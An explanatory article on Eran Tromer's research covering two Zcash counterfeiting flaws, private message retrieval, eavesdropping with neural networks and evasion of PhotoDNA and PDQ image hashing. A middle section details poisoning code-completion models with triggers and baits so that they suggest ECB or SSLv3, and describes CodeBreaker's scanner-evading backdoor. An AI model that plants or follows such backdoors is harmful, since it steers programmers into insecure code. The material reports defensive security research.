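Zcash's first proof system came from the 2014 von Neumann paper, which contained a mistake in its description of the setup. The setup published some extra numbers that honest provers didn't need. In these proofs, the verifier calculates the public part of a statement, such as the 81 in the earlier example, and the prover supplies the rest. A cheat could use the extra numbers to adjust the private part of a valid proof so that it cancelled out a change in the public part. Gabizon (2019) showed in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that this turned a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of any other. A proof about 81 could become a proof about 82, and in Zcash, a proof for a real payment could become a proof for a payment that created money from nothing.

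Sharing the setup among several people didn't protect against the attack, because an attacker didn't need *s*. Anyone who had the record of the setup could exploit the extra numbers in it, according to The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019).

Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*, reports that only four people knew about it while the company prepared a fix. They put the fix into a planned upgrade on 28 October, which switched Zcash to a different proof system. They warned two other currencies with the same problem in November and told the public on 5 February 2019. Some projects that used libsnark were unaffected, but at least one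 smaller currency, Bitcoin Private, still seemed vulnerable that day.

### The 2026 flaw in the Orchard circuit

The second flaw had a different cause. The circuit for Orchard, a pool of private coins that Zcash introduced in May 2022, left out a condition that a valid payment must meet. Orchard uses Halo 2, a later proof system that needs no trusted setup.

In the fourth-power example, the circuit has to require the same *u* in both multiplications. Without that condition, a cheat can calculate 2 × 2 = 4, then switch to 9 × 9 = 81, and pass every check without knowing the fourth root of 81. Orchard's missing condition affected a multiplication on an elliptic curve. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that an attacker could put false numbers into that multiplication and still pass the check.

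Ordinary testing tends to miss such a gap. zkSecurity (2026), a firm that audited Orchard after the discovery, explains that honest software always fills in matching numbers, so everything appears to work. The gap matters only when someone deliberately fills in numbers that don't match.

In April 2026 Shielded Labs, which helps develop Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws. He found this one on 29 May with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. With the model's help, he wrote a program that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network and would have worked on the real Zcash network. Zcash's developers suspended Orchard payments on 2 June and installed a corrected circuit the next day, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). The price of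 Zcash's currency, ZEC, fell by more than half after the disclosure.

### Looking for invisible counterfeits

In Bitcoin, anyone can add up the coins and see if there are too many. Zcash's private pools hide the amounts, and a payment with a forged proof looks the same as an honest one. So after each flaw was discovered, the developers could say only that they thought counterfeiting was unlikely.

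In 2019 the company argued that very few people had the expertise to find the mistake, and said it had seen no unusually large transfers. In 2026 Wilcox and colleagues made a similar argument, noting that the Orchard flaw had escaped expert cryptographers for years. This argument is reasonable about the past but less reassuring about the future, since Hornby needed only a day with a new AI model to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, took the uncertainty as evidence that blockchains are a bad idea in general. That goes too far, because the coins are hard to count due to Zcash's privacy, which doesn't affect blockchains with public amounts.

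The developers' remedy relies on the only thing that remains visible, the amount of money entering and leaving each pool. Suppose people have put 100 coins into Orchard and an attacker has forged another 20 inside it. A rule called a turnstile allows only 100 coins to leave. On 28 July 2026 Zcash opened a new pool, Ironwood, and closed Orchard to new money. Owners can still withdraw their coins from Orchard, subject to the turnstile's limit.

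The turnstile limits the damage but can't distinguish real coins from forged ones. If the attacker leaves first, the 20 coins left stranded will belong to honest users. It also can't quickly show that no counterfeiting took place, because forged coins might stay in Orchard. On the first day, The Block counted about 40,000 ZEC in Ironwood and 3.6 million still in Orchard. By 30 July, roughly 11% of the old balance had moved, according to the investment firm Galaxy.

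Ironwood uses the corrected Orchard circuit with small changes, and its developers backed it with formal verification, a computer-checked proof that the circuit enforces the right rules. zkSecurity had produced an early proof for Orchard in June and found no flaw that affected the corrected system. But its staff had translated the circuit by hand with AI assistance, so the proof could have missed a mistake if the translation differed from the real code. They were working on an automatic check for such differences.

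Coins in Ironwood also have a new format designed to let owners recover them if quantum computers break the current cryptography. Zcash Protocol Developers (2026) caution that the format doesn't make Ironwood resistant to quantum attacks.

### Compliance, private messages and secret bugs

Hiding payments also helps money launderers. In a 2023 law-journal article, Shlomit Azgad-Tromer, Joey Garcia and Tromer argued for both privacy and regulatory compliance on blockchains. Zero-knowledge proofs make this technically possible, because a payment can carry a proof that it follows a rule. For example, a sender could prove, without revealing who they are, that they aren't on a sanctions list. Someone still has to decide on the rules and keep the lists. If the authorities can also unmask users, so can anyone who steals or abuses that power.

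Another problem is finding a private payment. Bob's wallet has to try to decrypt every new payment on the ledger to see which ones are his, which is a lot of work for a phone. He could give a server the key to do it for him, but the server would then learn which payments he had received. Zeyu Liu and Tromer's oblivious message retrieval (2022) avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. The server works out an encrypted 1 for each message meant for Bob and an encrypted 0 for every other message, without being able to tell which is which. It multiplies each message by its number and adds up the results. If only the third of four messages is Bob's, the sum is

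0 × *m*₁ + 0 × *m*₂ + 1 × *m*₃ + 0 × *m*₄ = *m*₃,

which only Bob can decrypt. Finding several messages takes more than one such sum. *Publications* lists follow-up papers through 2026 that reduce the computation, communication and delay, and extend the method to groups.

Cheesecloth, which Tromer published in 2023 with Santiago Cuéllar, Bill Harris, James Parker and Stuart Pernsteiner, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that software has a flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw may face the same dilemma as the Zcash team in 2018, because publishing the details helps attackers, but users have little reason to believe a warning without details. Cheesecloth turns the program into a circuit, which the researcher uses to prove that they know an input that triggers the flaw. The proof keeps the input secret, but attackers still learn that the flaw exists.

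## What did he show about the security of machine learning?

Cheesecloth deals with flaws already in a program, but Tromer has also studied how an attacker could use a machine-learning model to add new ones. His earlier work in this area used neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to eavesdrop.

### Eavesdropping with neural networks

In *Beauty and the Burst* (2017), Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer trained a neural network to identify encrypted videos. Streaming services send a video in segments of a few seconds each, and a chase scene takes more data than a quiet one, so the traffic arrives in bursts, and encryption doesn't hide their sizes. Their YouTube detector recognised 98.8% of the streams it was meant to find and raised no false alarms. A script in a web advert could take the measurements while running on another device on the same home network. *Endangered Privacy*,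 a later paper on identifying videos at large scale, proposes a countermeasure.

Tromer and his colleagues then returned to sound in *Synesthesia* (Genkin, Pattani and colleagues, 2018). They worked out what a screen was showing from the faint noise of its power supply, which changes with the brightness of each row of pixels. Using recordings from a phone beside the screen, their neural network told 97 websites apart with 91% accuracy. Over a Google Hangouts call, it identified with 99.4% accuracy which of 11 windows the other person had open.

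That last figure is for the screen the network had trained on. On another screen of the same model, accuracy fell to about 10%, little better than guessing. Training on more screens helped. In a separate test with 25 websites and a high-quality microphone, networks trained on nine other screens averaged 61%.

### Poisoning a code-completion model

Code editors suggest how to finish the line a programmer is typing. By 2020 some of these suggestions came from language models trained on thousands of public repositories, which hold the files of software projects. Anyone can publish a repository, so an attacker can try to influence what such a model learns. In *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), Tromer and three co-authors investigated whether an attacker could make a model suggest insecure code. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security 2021.

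They tested two ways of doing this. In data poisoning, the attacker plants files in the public code that the model trains on. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) by training it further on such files. Model poisoning requires access to the model, which a rogue employee or a company hired to train it might have.

The attacker chooses a bait, which is an insecure suggestion, and a trigger, which is the code context where the model should make it. One trigger was a line where the programmer chooses how a cipher such as AES should handle a long message. The bait was ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of the message separately. Identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, so an encrypted picture may still show the outlines of large areas of one colour. The safer CBC mode hides this repetition by mixing each block with the encrypted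 version of the one before.

Another bait was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for securing internet connections. In Python, the programming language used in the study, its name looks much like "SSLv23", an option that, despite its name, selects newer and safer protocols. The remaining bait concerned keys made from passwords. A program should scramble the password at least 1,000 times to slow down anyone trying to guess it, but the poisoned model suggested a much lower number.

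To attack all users, the researchers added a line containing the bait to each of 800 ordinary Python files. To target a single project instead, they looked for text that appeared in many of the project's files but almost nowhere else, such as the name of one of its components. Some of the poisoned files paired this text with ECB, while others left it out and used a secure mode. From these examples, the model learned to recommend ECB mainly to people working on that project.

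One target was basicRAT, a small program written for research that controls another computer remotely. The researchers used a completion model based on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. At the line where basicRAT chooses its encryption mode, the original model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB, which is less secure, 3.8%. After targeted model poisoning, it gave ECB 100%. In four files from other projects, its average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Because the poisoning made suggestions in those files safer, a general check of the model's suggestions would probably have missed the attack.

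In a larger experiment, the researchers counted how often ECB was the model's top suggestion. It never was before the attacks. The results for GPT-2 after the attacks were as follows.

| Attack | ECB as top suggestion where intended | ECB as top suggestion elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted data poisoning | 100% | Not applicable |
| Untargeted model poisoning | 100% | Not applicable |
| Targeted data poisoning | 49.5% | 22.0% |
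| Targeted model poisoning | 73.6% | 0.3% |

Far more people can plant files than can tamper with a model, but planting files worked poorly as an attack on a single project. It succeeded about half the time on the target and also affected other projects, where someone might notice. As an attack on everyone, it was as effective as model poisoning for ECB and did not measurably reduce the model's overall accuracy.

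The ECB attack largely failed on Pythia, a different kind of completion model that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. After untargeted poisoning of either kind, Pythia suggested ECB first in at most 0.1% of cases, although ECB appeared more often among its top five suggestions. Untargeted data poisoning did, however, make SSLv3 its top suggestion 39.5% of the time. How well the attack works evidently depends on both the model and the bait.

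### Can defenders find the poison?

Schuster and colleagues tested two methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, that search for poisoned training files by looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal response to them. They gave the defender a big advantage by supplying examples of the attacker's own files, but both methods still flagged far too much legitimate code. Against the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, activation clustering caught 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures did best against one of the attacks on Pythia, where it caught every poisoned file but flagged 18% of the clean ones.

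Fine-pruning, which repairs the model instead of searching its data, worked better. The defender removes the least active parts of the network, then retrains it on a small set of trusted code. On GPT-2, this cut ECB from 100% of top suggestions to none. Accuracy fell by up to 2.3 percentage points on GPT-2 and 6.9 on Pythia, where the repair was also less complete.

The paper's abstract describes existing defences as "largely ineffective", which seems too harsh on fine-pruning. The researchers considered even 2.3 points a significant loss for a product that competes on accuracy. But a company that cared more about security might accept that loss, provided it had some code it could trust.

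A project can also protect itself by searching the training data for its own distinctive text. The researchers expected this to work well against targeted attacks, but each project would have to do it separately.

### From GPT-2 to newer models

The percentages in the 2020 study are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. Its GPT-2 model was tiny by current standards, with a little over 100 million parameters, and took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card. The researchers made most of the test files by inserting the relevant lines at random places in real code. Only the three case studies, including basicRAT, used lines that a project's own programmers had written.

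They also added the poisoned files directly to the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a repository selected. They argued that an attacker could do this, because model builders tended to choose popular projects and about 600 "stars", or user endorsements, were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000.

The study also did not test whether programmers would accept the bad suggestions. In their conference slides, Schuster and colleagues point to earlier research in which developers copied insecure code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. This makes the danger plausible, but people may treat a suggestion in an editor differently from an answer on a website. Some programmers also make these mistakes without a bad suggestion. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers noticed that basicRAT's encryption code might already be open to attack even with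 CBC.

Later researchers made the attack harder to detect. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit Schuster and colleagues with pioneering it, but note that ordinary security scanners can recognise the insecure code involved. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, produced insecure suggestions that got past both conventional scanners and GPT-4. Scanning a model's output would still catch the simpler attacks, but a clean scan doesn't prove that the code is safe.

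### Fooling the systems that scan images

A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image, unlike the hashes in Zerocash, which change completely if a single bit of the input changes. Online services use perceptual hashes to find copies of known child sexual abuse images without storing the images. They compare the hash of each uploaded picture with the hashes in a database and report a match if any is close enough.

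Tromer was also a co-author of *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), in which Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked two widely used systems, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ. More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). PhotoDNA's design is secret, so the researchers worked with what appeared to be a leaked copy. They reported their results to Microsoft and Facebook and did not publish their attack code.

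PDQ turns an image into a 256-bit hash, and the distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. For example, 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1. PhotoDNA shrinks the image, divides it into 36 overlapping regions and describes the edges in each region with four numbers, which makes a hash of 144 numbers. The distance between two of these hashes is the sum of the differences between their corresponding numbers.

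Prokos and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a harmless picture match an entry in the database. They tried small random changes to the picture, measured which ones brought its hash closer to the entry's hash, and repeated the process thousands of times. They needed only the entry's hash, not the picture it came from. Using ordinary photographs, they also showed that an attacker could alter a prohibited picture so that it no longer matched its own entry. In their example, PhotoDNA no longer matched an altered photograph of a boat with the original, although the two looked alike to a person.

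For the false matches, they used 30 random pairs of images and succeeded with all 30 on PDQ, in about three hours. The paper is inconsistent about PhotoDNA. Its text reports success with 17 of the 30 pairs, but its tables give success rates of 83% to 90%, depending on the version of the attack.

These results depend on how close two hashes must be to count as a match. The thresholds that companies use for PhotoDNA are secret, so the researchers set their own. They compared 157 different photographs and found that the smallest distance between any two was 92 on PDQ and 1,809 on PhotoDNA, so they counted anything within 90 on PDQ or 1,800 on PhotoDNA as a match. The PDQ threshold is fairly generous, since the hashes of two unrelated images typically differ in about 128 bits. The researchers could force even an exact match on PDQ, but this made the altered picture very noisy. A stricter threshold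 would therefore make false matches easier for a person to spot, though it would also miss more genuine copies. PhotoDNA was weaker in this respect, as one altered picture got within 342 of its target with only slight damage.

### What a false match would reveal

On an ordinary server, a false match does limited harm because the company can already see the picture, and an employee can check it before reporting anyone. With end-to-end encryption, however, only the sender and recipient are supposed to be able to read a message. Several proposals, including one that Apple prototyped, would check pictures for matches on the user's own device and reveal only the matching ones to the company, so a false match in the hash would expose a private picture.

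An official who wants to know who is sharing a political cartoon could alter a prohibited image until its hash matches the cartoon's, and get the altered image added to the database. The system would then flag everyone who sends the cartoon. Human reviewers might see that the match is false, but only after seeing a private picture and learning who sent it.

The attacker must get an image into the database and find out about the matches, so this attack is most plausible for a government or an insider. Such insiders exist, according to US prosecutors, who in 2019 charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. The paper therefore makes a strong case against letting a perceptual hash decide when encryption applies, but a much weaker one against scanning on ordinary servers, where reviewers can correct false matches and the databases are confidential.

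*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports successful attacks that reconstruct pictures from their PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple NeuralHash hashes. Prokos and colleagues did not test for this, and earlier evidence on PhotoDNA conflicted. If a hash can reveal what a picture shows, a leaked database could expose the victims it is meant to protect.

### A small part of his work

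Machine learning looks more like a sideline for Tromer than a change of direction. Most of his papers since 2023 are about cryptography, including private message retrieval and calculations on encrypted data. *Publications* lists three papers under artificial intelligence and machine learning: the ones on code completion and perceptual hashing, and a 2012 paper with Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir about using more data to speed up training. The two eavesdropping studies are listed under side channels. Roei Schuster, the lead author on code completion, also co-wrote both eavesdropping studies and the perceptual-hashing paper, so this line of work owes a good deal to his collaboration with Tromer.

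Tromer's home page lists machine-learning security among his "other research interests". Neither that page nor his publication list includes a statement on the wider risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. His views on those questions cannot be inferred from his papers on particular attacks.
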